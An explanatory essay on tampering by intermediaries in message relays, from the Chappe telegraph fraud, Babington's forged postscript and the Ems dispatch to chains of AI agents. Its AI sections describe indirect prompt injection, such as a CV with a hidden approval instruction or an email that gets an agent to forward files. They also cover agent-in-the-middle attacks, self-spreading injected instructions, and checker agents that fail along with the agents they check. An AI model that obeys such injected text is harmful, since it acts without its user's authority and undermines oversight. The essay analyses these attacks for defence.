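# Tampering by intermediaries in message relays, from the optical telegraph to chains of AI agents

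## What can an intermediary do to a message?

Most messages reach their recipients through intermediaries, such as couriers, postal clerks, telegraph operators, banks, mail servers and now AI agents, and each intermediary has a chance to change the message on the way. Senders and recipients have used seals, codes, secret numbers and cryptography to guard against tampering.

A carrier can change how an order is understood without altering its text, as happened in the Crimean War. On 25 October 1854, at Balaklava, the British commander Lord Raglan saw Russian troops hauling away captured guns and wanted his cavalry to stop them. Richard Airey signed the order for him, and Captain Louis Nolan carried it to Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry. The text, which the National Army Museum's *In Their Own Words* puts in context, did not specify which guns. Lucan could not see the captured ones from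 his position, so he asked. Nolan waved an arm towards a different Russian battery, at the end of a valley with more artillery along its sides. Lucan passed the order to the Light Brigade, which charged that battery and had 260 of its 673 men killed, wounded or captured.

Nobody altered the written order, and the National Army Museum reproduces the wording Airey signed. The harm came from what the courier added when he delivered it. His motive is unknown because he was the first man to die in the charge.

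A relay is a person, machine or program that receives a message and passes it on, as Nolan and Lucan did. The endpoints are the original sender and the final recipient, here Raglan and the brigade. An insider is a person or system that has legitimate access to a relay and either misuses that access or has been taken over by someone else. Examples include a bribed telegraph clerk and a mail server under a thief's control.

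### What a relay can do

A relay starts with an advantage over other attackers, because the message comes to it. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, wrote the standard account of this for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets the internet's technical standards. A machine off the path can send forged messages but usually cannot see the replies. A machine on the path can do a good deal more. It can:

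- read the message, and use what is in it (a card number, a share price);
- delay it until the contents have gone stale;
- drop it, so that the recipient never learns of it;
- misroute it to the wrong recipient;
- alter it, for instance by putting a new delivery address on an order while the buyer's card number stays in place;
- insert something into genuine traffic, as two bankers arranged on the French state telegraph in the 1830s;
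- forge a whole message in somebody else's name;
- shorten it so that the meaning changes, by cutting "pay the supplier once the goods arrive" after the third word.

An intermediary can do several of these without understanding the contents. Rescorla and Korver give the example of an encrypted request for a stock trade. An attacker who cannot read the request can still record it and send it again, and the trade goes through twice. Delaying a message takes even less skill. The IETF's threat list for protocols that set computers' clocks has separate entries for delaying packets and for removing them, because a time signal that arrives late gives the wrong time.

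Shortening a message is easy to overlook because every remaining word is the sender's own. It is also one of the easier frauds to commit on paper. Pen marks are hard to remove, as Rescorla and Korver point out, but anyone can add a few or cut the page. Electronic text lacks even the protection of ink, because an attacker can copy out the useful parts, add others and send a new message that shows no sign of the changes.

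### Four properties that can fail separately

The security of a message involves at least four separate properties, though people tend to speak of it as one. A message can have three of them and still do damage.

| Property | What it means | A case in which it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The message arrives as the sender sent it, or with permitted changes only | A relay changes the delivery address on a genuine order that contained nothing secret |
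| Authenticity | The message really comes from the sender it names | A stranger writes to a newspaper under a neighbour's name; anyone may write in, and the letter arrives word for word |
| Authorisation | The sender was entitled to give that instruction | A clerk signs a payment order with the clerk's own valid key, for a sum above the clerk's limit |
| Secrecy | Nobody but the intended recipient reads the message | Someone copies a card number in transit, and the order arrives untouched |

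Integrity is worth little without authenticity, because a message that arrives unaltered may still be a forgery. Authenticity is also different from authorisation, and Rescorla and Korver warn that people sometimes mistake proof of identity for permission. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It identifies the key that signed the message, but does not show whether the key's holder is allowed to move money, for example. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents: "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". A system that checks only signatures gives its powers to anyone who holds the key, including someone who stole it.

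At Balaklava the written order was intact, authentic and authorised. Raglan had not separately authorised Nolan's gesture, but Lucan acted on it as though it were part of the order.

### Checks between neighbours and checks between endpoints

A hop-by-hop check takes place between two neighbouring relays and covers only the link between them. An end-to-end check is one that the final recipient can make against the original sender without trusting anyone in between.

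E-mail can be protected on each connection or from sender to recipient. A message usually travels from server to server over encrypted connections, often with TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages. This encryption protects the message while it moves between servers but not while it is stored on one, and the recipient cannot reliably confirm that the sender proved an identity to the first server. If the sender signs the message itself, the signature travels with it through every server, and the recipient can check it on arrival.

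*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes the classic argument for the second approach, using the example of copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may misread, a program may make a mistake while copying, memory may glitch, the network may lose or change bits, and either machine may crash. A perfect network would remove only the network errors, so the transfer program has to finish with its own check. B reads the stored copy back, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents), and returns it to A for comparison with the original. Checks along the way can then save time by catching errors early, but the result no longer depends on them. The paper also describes a case at M.I.T. in which every hop had its own checksum, but a faulty gateway corrupted files while they were inside it.

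They were mostly concerned with accidents, but their reasoning applies more strongly to an insider, who works exactly where link checks don't reach.

End-to-end checks have limits too. A signature cannot reveal that a message never arrived, and a replayed message passes the check unless the sender included a serial number or something similar. Somebody also has to manage the keys. *MIRROR* (2026), a proposal for protecting messages between AI agents, starts from this problem. It argues that TLS gives no protection against an intermediary where the encrypted link ends, and that end-to-end signatures would, but only if private keys were issued, stored and replaced inside every agent framework. A plain signature check also compares the text received with the text sent, so it fails after any change, even one the relay was supposed to make.

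### A chain of AI agents

AI agents break that assumption. An agent is a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) connected to tools that let it act, for example by opening a web page, running code or sending a payment. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chatbot, which can write a travel itinerary, with an agent, which can buy the tickets. Agents are increasingly built for particular jobs, so a task like booking a trip often involves several, perhaps belonging to different companies. The survey describes Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (November 2024), which connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol (April 2025), which connects them to each other.

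An agent pipeline is a chain of agents in which each agent works on the previous one's output. Suppose a user asks for a refundable hotel room in Lisbon for under 150 euros a night.

1. The orchestrator, the agent that splits the task and hands out the parts, writes an assignment: find hotels in Lisbon that meet these conditions.
2. A reading agent searches the web, opens a dozen pages and copies out the passages that look relevant.
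3. A summarising agent boils those passages down to a short list with a recommendation.
4. An acting agent, which has access to the booking system and the user's card, receives the recommendation and books the room.

The agent with the card may never see the user's request or the web pages. It works from text that other agents wrote, and if one of them left the word "refundable" out of the summary, even with no attacker involved, nothing in that text would reveal the omission. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) treats every model-written message in such a chain as a place where a requirement can disappear or change. Loss and tampering look the same to the user, who gets a room that cannot be cancelled either way, but the paper separates them because the remedies differ. Designers have to make requirements explicit and checkable to guard against loss, and protect the integrity of messages to guard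 against tampering.

Safin and colleagues built a chain of this sort for their experiments. A Supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order, a Researcher retrieves documents, a Validator approves or refuses, and an Executor makes real changes to a database. They warn that agents may accept instructions or summaries from one another without checking whether the sender had the authority to give them. Computer scientists have long called the result a confused deputy, in which a component with few privileges gets a more privileged one to misuse powers it legitimately holds.

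### When data turns into instructions

A telegraph clerk could distinguish the text of a telegram from a supervisor's instructions. A language model receives messages and instructions as one run of text, with no fixed boundary between them. That text may contain the developer's standing rules, the previous agent's message and the contents of a web page, and the model continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

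Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in an AI system's input that the system wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve the application, and the system does. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something it will later process.

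The title draws a comparison with an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train the model to give them less weight, which helps, but the model itself has no built-in separation between commands and data. The attack may therefore never go away entirely. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises limiting what it can do when confused.

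In the CV case, integrity and authenticity both hold, because the document arrives exactly as its author wrote it and comes from the person it names. Authorisation fails, because a candidate may submit a CV but may not instruct the recruiter's software. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) defines a stricter condition for such cases, "instruction integrity", under which every action of an agent must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. An agent asked to summarise an e-mail violates this condition if it instead obeys a line in the e-mail and forwards the user's files to a stranger, even though the e-mail arrived unaltered.

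Attackers can also intercept and rewrite the messages between agents without taking over the agents themselves. This is called an agent-in-the-middle attack, and it puts the attacker in the position of a dishonest courier. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2025), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, list message injection and impersonation as the channels that open up once several agents work together. Encrypting the links helps against an outsider, but it does nothing about an agent that has picked up an attacker's sentence from a web page and passes it on as its own finding. Rescorla and Korver's threat model assumed that the attacker controlled the channel and that the machines at either end were uncompromised; they called protection without that second assumption "extraordinarily difficult".

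### The arithmetic of chains

Longer chains offer more places to attack. Suppose that each of *n* relays is corrupt with probability *q*, independently of the others. One relay is honest with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them are honest with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one is corrupt is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 2% and *n* = 10, the chance that at least one relay is corrupt is about 18%. It is about 8% with four relays and just over 50% with 35. For a ten-relay chain to be as safe as a single 2% relay, each relay would need a *q* of about 0.2%. The 2% is only an illustration, and a corrupt relay does not always lead to a successful fraud, because a later check may catch it.

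The formula's weakest assumption is that intermediaries are corrupted independently. This is a reasonable first guess for telegraph clerks, because bribing one does not bribe the next. But agents often run on the same model, and a text that fools one copy may well fool the others. In the extreme case, ten agents that each have a 2% chance of being corrupt are always corrupt together or honest together. The chance of at least one corrupt agent then falls from 18% to 2%, but in those cases all ten are corrupt, including any that the designers put there to check the rest. A worker and its checker are therefore both corrupt 2% of the time, fifty times as often as if they were independent (2% of 2%, or 0.04%).

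Real agents do seem to fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. For two independent agents that each failed one mission in ten, the figure would be about 5%. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this correlation, but also choosing a different vendor brought no significant further reduction. No attacker was involved in these failures, so the 90% figure does not directly apply to tampering. It does count against the usual practice of estimating a pipeline's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts.

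Forecasting experiments support the same conclusion. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.679, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across different models the correlation was lower, at 0.396, but ten agents were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters.

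The shared weakness helps an attacker. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single adversarial prompt can cause every agent built on the same model to fail, and that their agreement then looks like confirmation. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) adds that if an agent and the agent assigned to check it are both compromised, there is no longer an independent check.

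Agents may not be independent even when each runs on a different model, because they exchange messages. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) cites work by Lee and Tiwari (2024) on injected instructions that copy themselves, which one compromised agent can pass to every agent it communicates with. In a telegraph relay, a bribed clerk could send a garbled message to the next station, but that message did not cause the clerk who received it to start tampering too.

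## How did two bankers use the French state telegraph for two years?

In the 1830s the brothers François and Joseph Blanc dealt in government bonds in Bordeaux, where news of the Paris market arrived several days late. They bribed an operator on the state telegraph to add extra signals to official messages, and for about two years they learned of price movements before other dealers did. The telegraph was optical, a chain of towers with jointed arms on their roofs. Each operator watched the previous tower through a telescope and copied its signals. The operators checked one another's copies at every step, but the extra signals passed every check.

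### The Chappe telegraph

Claude Chappe and his brothers opened the first line, from Paris to Lille, in 1794. According to *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field, 1994), the network of the 1840s had almost 5,000 kilometres of line and more than 530 relay stations. The stations stood 8 to 10 kilometres apart, on hilltops, church belfries and purpose-built towers. One or two operators worked each station, with a telescope pointing each way along the line. On the roof was a beam about 4.6 metres long, called the regulator, with a shorter arm, called an indicator, hinged at each end. The operator moved all three from indoors with a small copy of the arms, which showed him the position of those on the roof.

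The number of signals depended on how many positions a man could tell apart at 10 kilometres. The Chappes found by experiment that 45 degrees was the smallest usable difference in angle, which would have given each indicator eight positions. They dropped one of the eight because an indicator stretched straight out looked too much like one folded in. The regulator's position counted only when it was horizontal or vertical. That made 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 signals. The service kept six for running the line and used the other 92 for text.

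Each pair of signals identified a word, phrase or name in a codebook. The first signal gave the page and the second gave the line. The codebook had 92 pages with 92 entries on each, or 8,464 in all. Setting and confirming one signal took about twenty seconds, so spelling messages out letter by letter would have been too slow.

The operators never saw the codebooks. According to the Musée de La Poste, the French postal museum, only the directors of a line could decode its messages. This kept state business secret from a workforce of about 1,000 men, many of them army veterans hired locally. It also meant that operators could not tell whether a signal made sense.

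One of the service signals cancelled the signal before it. An operator who had sent a wrong position sent the cancellation next, and whoever decoded the message left both out. Field lists the cancellation with the earliest code, which had ten signals for numerals and fifteen for managing traffic. The later system also kept a signal for marking errors.

### What the towers checked

Each signal went from one tower to the next in a fixed order.

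1. The first operator set his two indicators while the regulator stood at a slant, which marked the signal as provisional.
2. The second operator read the indicators through his telescope and set his own to match, also on a slant.
3. The first operator looked to see whether the copy was right. If it was, he swung his regulator to the horizontal or the vertical, which made the signal final.
4. The second operator noted which way the regulator had gone. He waited until the third tower had copied his indicators, and then finalised the signal in the same way.

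This hop-by-hop check worked well for its purpose. It caught misread angles, careless operation and neighbours who were not at their posts. It also caught mishearing inside a tower. Where two men were on duty, one watched and called out the position in a kind of shorthand ("dix ciel quinze terre", ten sky fifteen earth) while the other worked the controls. If the second man misheard, the operator in the tower behind would see the wrong angle.

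The check could not establish where a signal had come from. Suppose the fifth operator in a line makes one up. The sixth copies it correctly, the fifth confirms the copy, and everyone from there to the end of the line follows the rules. Only the fourth operator is in a position to object. He will probably notice if the fifth replaces a signal, because he is waiting to see his own copied. But if the fifth adds a signal and then cancels it, the fourth sees at most a colleague making a mistake and correcting it.

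A few larger "divisional" stations made a second kind of check. According to the historian Geoffrey Wilson, whom Field cites, only these stations wrote messages down, decoded them and encoded them again. This removed the errors that had built up, since a director who found a cancelled signal didn't pass it on. Prussia's telegraph, which kept a written record at every station, was considerably slower.

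### Gloves by coach, signals by tower

The Blancs traded the *rente*, the French state's bonds, whose price moved first in Paris. In *1834*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2018) quotes the journalist Tom Standage, who says other Bordeaux dealers tried messengers and carrier pigeons. The telegraph was much faster than a coach, but the state kept it for itself. Claude Chappe had suggested selling the service to merchants and bankers, but the government accepted only his proposal to telegraph the results of the national lottery. It made that exception for a financial reason, as speculators in the provinces were taking their own bets between the close of the official betting office and the arrival of the results.

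The outline of the Blancs' scheme is well established, but some details come only from a reader's comment under Schneier's post. The comment summarises a report of the indictment in the Paris newspaper *Journal des débats* of 29 January 1837. The sequence below combines these sources.

1. An accomplice in Paris followed the price of the *rente*. When it moved by more than an agreed amount, he sent a small parcel by mail coach to Tours, some 200 kilometres to the south-west.
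2. The parcel held gloves or other small items of clothing, and the choice of item told the recipient what the market had done.
3. Guibout, a telegraph operator at Tours, added a false signal to an official message going out to Bordeaux and followed it with the cancellation.
4. The towers between Tours and Bordeaux copied both signals, as they copied everything.
5. Outside Bordeaux a former telegraph operator was watching the local tower through a telescope. He recognised the false signal and told the Blancs.
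6. The official who decoded the message at the end of the line left out the cancelled signal and delivered the government's text.
7. The Blancs bought or sold before the coach arrived with the news.

The sources disagree about how the parcels worked. The Association Musée du Génie (2024), which supports the museum of the French army's engineers, describes white or grey gloves, depending on whether the price had risen. In the newspaper report, as the reader gives it, the type of item (gloves, socks or neckties) showed the direction of the change and the colour showed its size. Under either account, one false signal would have been enough, because there were 92 possible positions, far more than were needed to show the direction and size of a price change.

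According to the same summary, two employees at Tours each received 1,500 francs for joining, then 150 francs a month and 20 francs for every message they passed. Their ordinary pay was 1.50 francs a day. The Paris accomplice sent 121 parcels, or about five a month over two years. If each Tours employee collected the bonus every time, he made roughly 7,500 francs in total, more than thirteen years' wages. These figures come through a newspaper and then an anonymous reader, so they are a better guide to the scale of the bribes than to the exact amounts.

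The Blancs needed to bribe very few of the line's operators. Bordeaux is about 300 kilometres from Tours, which at the usual spacing means some thirty to forty towers, and there is no sign that the brothers paid anyone in them. The honest operators relayed the false signal accurately because their neighbours were checking. A longer line would not have cost the brothers more in bribes.

### Why Tours?

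The bankers appear to have sent the news by coach as far as Tours because of the telegraph director there. Both the Association Musée du Génie and the summary of the indictment describe dispatches from Paris being decoded at Tours and then sent on to Bordeaux. Bribing someone in Paris and using the telegraph the whole way would have been quicker, but a false signal added anywhere north of Tours would have gone no further than the director. Tours was the first place where they could add one that would reach Bordeaux.

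Tampering at Tours had another advantage. In the middle of a line, the operator at the previous tower watched to see that his signal was copied. But messages leaving Tours were freshly encoded, so no tower to the north had a signal to compare with them. To catch Guibout, someone would have had to compare the director's coded text with the arms on the roof, and the routine that Field describes includes no such step.

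Several other people along the route handled the message or read it, and none of them had grounds for suspicion.

| Who might have noticed | What that person could compare | Why nothing looked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The director at Tours | The incoming dispatch and his codebook | Guibout added the false signal after the director had finished |
| The operator of the next tower | Guibout's arms and his own | The copy was correct, and he had no codebook |
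| The decoder at Bordeaux | The full run of signals and his codebook | The cancellation marked the signal as an ordinary mistake |
| The official who received the dispatch | The decoded text and what he expected to hear | The text was complete and accurate |

By the time a tower saw the cancellation, it had already passed the false signal to the next tower, so the operator could only send the correction after it. A tower that recognised the cancellation might have been able to remove the false signal if the service had told every tower to hold each signal until the following one arrived. At twenty seconds a tower, this would have added about twelve minutes between Tours and Bordeaux, a small delay on a clear day but an unwelcome one on a line that fog or nightfall could close at any moment.

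Accounts differ on where the service audited its traffic. In Standage's version, an official removed errors only at the end of the line, but then the detour by coach makes no sense, because a false signal from Paris would have reached Bordeaux just as well. Wilson gives Orléans as an example of a divisional station on this route, which is compatible with decoding at Tours too, since Orléans lies between Tours and Paris. The scheme could not have worked if another station south of Tours had also decoded the messages and removed errors. The accounts leave open whether no station there decoded messages or one did but let corrected errors through.

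### A true dispatch with something added

Suppose an official message consisted of the signals A, B, C and D. South of Tours the towers showed A, B, X, *cancel*, C, D. The decoder at Bordeaux wrote down A, B, C, D. A prefect who compared his copy with the original in Paris would have found them identical. The two extra signals would have delayed his message by less than a minute.

So the dispatch kept its integrity and really did come from the ministry, but Guibout was not authorised to send anything of his own. Computer security specialists would call this a covert channel, a way of passing information through a system by a route its designers never intended for that purpose. An end-to-end check on the text would have missed it, and so would a modern digital signature, because the text was exactly what the sender had signed.

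It would have been better for Tours to report how many signals each dispatch contained, because Bordeaux would then have found two too many. A tally of mistakes by operator might also have worked, since one man was making about five extra errors a month. Investigators eventually compiled something like this from records that somebody had evidently kept, and the court file includes a list of Guibout's errors during 1833 and 1834.

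Accounts of the method differ. The Association Musée du Génie says the operator added signals after the official dispatches, while Standage says he inserted a false signal and a cancellation within them. Standage's version is more likely, because the court papers include a document on Guibout's deliberate errors and the newspaper summary also mentions errors. In both versions, the government's text would have arrived intact.

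Readers often first meet the telegraph fraud in Alexandre Dumas's *The Count of Monte Cristo*, published in the 1840s, which describes a different crime. The Count bribes a telegraph operator to send a false report about Spain so that he can ruin the banker Danglars. Danglars hears the report through a government contact and sells his Spanish bonds in a panic. He loses a fortune when the report is corrected and the price recovers.

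In Dumas's novel, the dispatch itself is false and deceives the people who receive it. This is a harder trick on a Chappe line because an operator without a codebook could not compose a false report, so the Count has to bring the signals with him. Dumas also understood how the neighbouring operators would react. The man in the tower behind sees that the signals differ from the ones he sent and gestures frantically, while the man in front copies them faithfully and sends them on to Paris.

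The Count's method is also exposed as soon as the truth arrives, so he can hardly use it twice. The Blancs' dispatches were all true, and no recipient had reason to complain. Other bond dealers in Bordeaux lost money, but they had no access to the telegraph and no way of knowing that it was connected to their losses.

### Discovery, trial and a muddle over dates

The scheme came to light in 1836, though not through the towers' checks. In Standage's account, the corrupt operator at Tours fell ill and told a friend he hoped would replace him. In the newspaper summary, a dying employee tried to pass the business on. Neither version makes clear who this was. If the man did die, he was probably the second employee at Tours, since the reader's summary counts Guibout among the survivors.

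In 1833 the network had only 34 inspectors for about a thousand operators, and their main job was to keep the line running. Men earning 1.50 francs a day who suddenly had money and kept receiving parcels of gloves might eventually have attracted attention, but it was a confidant who exposed them.

Investigators found signals in Guibout's house. The case went to the assizes of Indre-et-Loire, the criminal court at Tours. The *Gazette des Tribunaux*, a court-reporting newspaper, covered it in December 1836 and January 1837. These dates fit the usual dating of the fraud to 1834 to 1836, which the Musée de La Poste also gives. The list of errors from 1833 may mean that investigators suspected the fraud had started earlier, or that they wanted a sample of Guibout's honest mistakes for comparison.

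Field writes that in 1834 the authorities closed a private line between Paris and Rouen, after a scandal in which Bordeaux speculators had corrupted telegraph operators. If this was the Blanc affair, the date is two years too early. It could have been another case, since the Association Musée du Génie also mentions secret use of the telegraph between Paris and Lyon, but Field's description fits the Blancs so closely that a dating error seems more likely.

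The brothers went free. According to the Association, the court could not convict them because no statute had defined the state's telegraph monopoly, and Standage gives much the same reason. Some accounts add that they were jailed while awaiting trial and fined for bribing the operators. The fine is compatible with their going free, since a court could have punished the bribery while finding no law against misusing the telegraph. But none of these accounts quotes the verdict, so it is uncertain whether the brothers were fined or what happened to the telegraph employees.

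### The law of 1837

Parliament first made unauthorised signalling an offence in 1837. The Musée de La Poste quotes the law, which applied to anyone who "transmits without authorisation signals from one place to another", whether by telegraph machine or any other means. The penalty was one month to one year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs. The minimum fine was nearly two years' pay for a tower operator.

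The government had wanted such a law for years, so the museum is only partly right to present it as a response to the fraud. In 1832 a businessman named Alexandre Ferrier began raising money for a private telegraph network, with the support of the prime minister, Casimir Perier, and some forty deputies. Ferrier built the line from Paris to Rouen and was negotiating with the interior ministry over the rest. According to the Association Musée du Génie, the ministry broke off the talks in June 1833 and decided to seek a legal monopoly. By the usual dating, this was before the Blancs sent their first signal.

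Their case did suit the government's argument against private telegraphs, which ministers feared would serve rebels and speculators. France had seen a series of uprisings up to 1835, and many deputies considered trading on early news little better than theft. One of them, Fulchiron, called it "brigandage" against people who did not yet know the Paris prices.

Vatimesnil, on the opposing side, favoured private use and compared the telegraph with the post. The state had a monopoly on letters too, but it carried everybody's letters and earned money from them. He argued that a telegraph monopoly that excluded the public would bring in nothing and would deprive commerce of the fastest means of communication in the country. He wanted the state either to allow private lines or to carry private messages at a fixed charge.

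The interior minister, Adrien de Gasparin, answered that the telegraph could not be shared in the way the post could. A mail coach brought hundreds of letters at once, and one letter could contradict another. A telegraph line carried only a few messages a day, and if bad weather stopped transmission after the first, its sender might have the news to himself until the next morning. Later figures support his point about delays. In 1842 and 1843, only 64 per cent of dispatches arrived on the day they were sent, and in winter only 33 per cent. Gasparin concluded that private lines would end up with the richest speculators, and that only a state monopoly could prevent a private one.

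His argument explains why the state should control the line, but it has little bearing on an operator who takes bribes. The Blancs had used the government's own telegraph and staff, and the state already had a monopoly over the telegraph in practice. The new law made it easier to punish the next operator who added extra signals as Guibout had, since these were plainly unauthorised transmissions. It applied equally to a merchant signalling from his own roof, and it imposed no new check on the towers.

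The public could not use the telegraph until March 1851, when electric lines were already replacing the towers. The clerks who handled private messages could read them, so many senders began to protect their telegrams with their own codes.

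## How were letters and telegrams altered on the way, and how did users respond?

A code keeps telegraph clerks from reading a message, but it does not show who wrote it. People mistook secrecy for proof of authorship long before the telegraph. In 1586 Elizabeth I's spymaster, Francis Walsingham, relied on that mistake when he had a paragraph added to a coded letter from Mary, Queen of Scots.

### A forged postscript

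In July 1586 Anthony Babington, a young Catholic gentleman, wrote to Mary Stuart, the deposed queen of Scots, who had been in English custody for eighteen years. He offered to free her and told her that six gentlemen would kill Elizabeth. Walsingham already controlled the route their letters took. *The Gallows Letter* (Bryson, 2022) describes how the letters travelled in beer barrels and how Walsingham's codebreaker, Thomas Phelippes, deciphered each one before it was resealed and sent on.

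Mary replied on 17 July with a long letter in cipher. She discussed ports, foreign troops and three ways of getting her out of the house. She advised Babington on when to set the six gentlemen to work, but did not ask who they were. Walsingham wanted their names, so Phelippes drafted a postscript in the same cipher, written as if from Mary, asking for the names and rank of the six so that she could give further advice. Pollen (1922), in *Mary Queen of Scots and the Babington Plot*, thinks the addition probably dates from 29 July, the day a servant in a blue coat handed Babington the letter. The evidence for the forgery is unusually strong. Phelippes's draft survives with his own label on it, Babington described the request in his first confession, and Walsingham mentioned the postscript in a letter to Phelippes.

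Babington had some reason to doubt the letter, because a stranger had brought it, with instructions in a covering note not to be inquisitive. But it was in the cipher he used with Mary, and he seems to have taken that as proof that she had written all of it. The same table is used to read and write a cipher of this kind, so once Phelippes had worked it out, he could do both. Mary enclosed a fuller cipher alphabet for future use, which Phelippes also saw. She told Babington to burn the letter, and when he did, he destroyed the only sheet that anyone could have checked for a second person's handwriting.

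The trick failed to produce the names. Babington answered on 3 August that his next letter would give the details, but he never sent one. The same day, Walsingham told Phelippes he feared the postscript had made Babington suspicious. Walsingham's men still caught Babington on 14 August. Commissioners tried Mary in October, and she was beheaded in February 1587.

The forgery also weakened the government's evidence. The government's text of Mary's letter came from Phelippes, and Pollen argues that ministers dared not rely on him publicly, because a man who had forged one paragraph might have forged others. The copy of Babington's confession that lawyers read out in court stops just before his sentence about the names.

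Historians still disagree about how much Phelippes changed. Bryson writes that Walsingham also had several passages in the body of the letter amended. Pollen accepts everything except the postscript as genuine, even though he was a Jesuit who sympathised with Mary. He relies heavily on Babington and four other men, whose accounts of the letter match the surviving text. But those men knew only the letter that arrived, so they could not confirm that it matched the one Mary sent. Her two secretaries could, and they confirmed the text in guarded terms while under arrest. Pollen's view still seems more likely, because a forger could add a postscript with a few more symbols at the end of the letter, while changing the body would probably have meant writing out the whole letter again.

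### Bismarck shortens a telegram

Phelippes had no permission from Mary or Babington to change anything, but Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman, had his king's permission to publish the news in a telegram he altered in 1870.

Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia, had accepted an offer of the Spanish throne. France objected, and on 12 July Leopold's candidacy ended. The next day the French ambassador, Count Benedetti, approached Wilhelm at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to approve such a candidacy again. Wilhelm refused. Abeken, an official who was with the king, sent Bismarck an account in a coded telegram at 3:10 that afternoon.

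Bismarck consulted the war minister and the chief of staff, then gave the newspapers his own version of Abeken's telegram. In English translation, the original has about 250 words, while Bismarck's text, in *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)*, has 105.

| | Abeken's telegram | Bismarck's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Benedetti stops the king on the promenade and makes his demand | Spain has already told France officially of the withdrawal, and Benedetti then makes his demand |
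| The king's first answer | He refuses in person, "somewhat severely", and explains that nobody can give such a promise for ever | Left out |
| What changes next | The king receives the news he had told Benedetti he was waiting for | Left out |
| The king's second answer | An adjutant tells Benedetti that the news has come and that the king has nothing further to say | The king "thereupon" refuses to see Benedetti, and an adjutant tells him that the king has nothing further to say |

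Bismarck invented very little. He wrote a new opening, which made the French demand look unnecessary, and cut the king's conversation with the ambassador and the news that followed it. In Abeken's account, the king declines a second meeting partly because the awaited confirmation has arrived and partly because of the demand. Bismarck's cuts made this snub much sharper, because the king now appeared to hear the demand and refuse to see the ambassador again.

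German readers of the edited dispatch saw an unacceptable French ultimatum. French readers saw a rude rejection of a sincere attempt to settle the crisis, according to the commentary on Abeken and Bismarck's *Ems Dispatch, Bismarck's Edited Version (Page 1) (July 13, 1870)*. France declared war on 19 July. The wording was only partly to blame, because Bismarck wanted a war and the French government chose to declare one.

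Bismarck's memoirs quote the last sentence of Abeken's telegram, which let him decide whether to tell Prussia's ambassadors and the press about the demand and its rejection. It set no limits on how he should word the news. Newspaper readers therefore had a genuine, authorized statement from the Prussian government. A signature would have confirmed that, but to discover what Bismarck had cut, readers would have needed Abeken's telegram, which he had.

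### One dot and 300,000 pounds of wool

Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, lost a large sum because of a change to a telegram that apparently nobody intended. On 16 June 1887 he telegraphed William Toland, his buyer in Kansas, in a mix of private code words and ordinary English. The word "bay" meant "I have bought" and "quo" meant 500,000 pounds. Decoded, the message reported that Primrose had bought 500,000 pounds of wool of all kinds and had perhaps sold half of it.

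Toland's copy had "buy" instead of "bay". In the Morse code of the time, *a* was a dot and a dash, and *u* was two dots and a dash, so one extra dot had turned a report into an order. Toland had already bought 50,000 pounds and was waiting for further orders, as Primrose had instructed. He now bought about 300,000 pounds more. Primrose, who had paid $1.15 for the telegram, lost over $20,000 settling with the sellers.

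The U.S. Supreme Court's *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Company* (1894) traces the error to the link between Brookville, a relay station in Kansas, and Ellis, which received the message from Brookville. Western Union's offices kept copies of what their operators wrote down, and the copy at Brookville had "bay" where the copy at Ellis had "buy". One operator at Brookville had taken the message down and another had sent it on. The court could not tell whether the fault lay in the first operator's handwriting, the second operator's reading or sending, or the hearing of the operator at Ellis.

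Toland also had a warning. The same stretch of line turned the first word, "despot", into "destroy", which changed its meaning from "yours of the fifteenth received" to "yours of the seventeenth received". Toland read this on the sixteenth, and the justices thought the future date should have put him on his guard.

Western Union limited its liability through terms printed on the back of its form. For an extra half of the normal price, a sender could have a message telegraphed back to the first office for comparison. If the sender declined, the company would refund no more than the fee, even when its own staff had been negligent. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld these terms.

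- A telegraph company does not have the strict liability of a railway carrying goods. It can see what a crate contains and ask what it is worth, but it cannot judge the value of a message.
- The company had not escaped liability altogether, because it offered to accept more for a higher price.
- Damages cover losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract. Primrose had written in a code that the operators could not understand, so they had no idea that 500,000 pounds of wool depended on one vowel.

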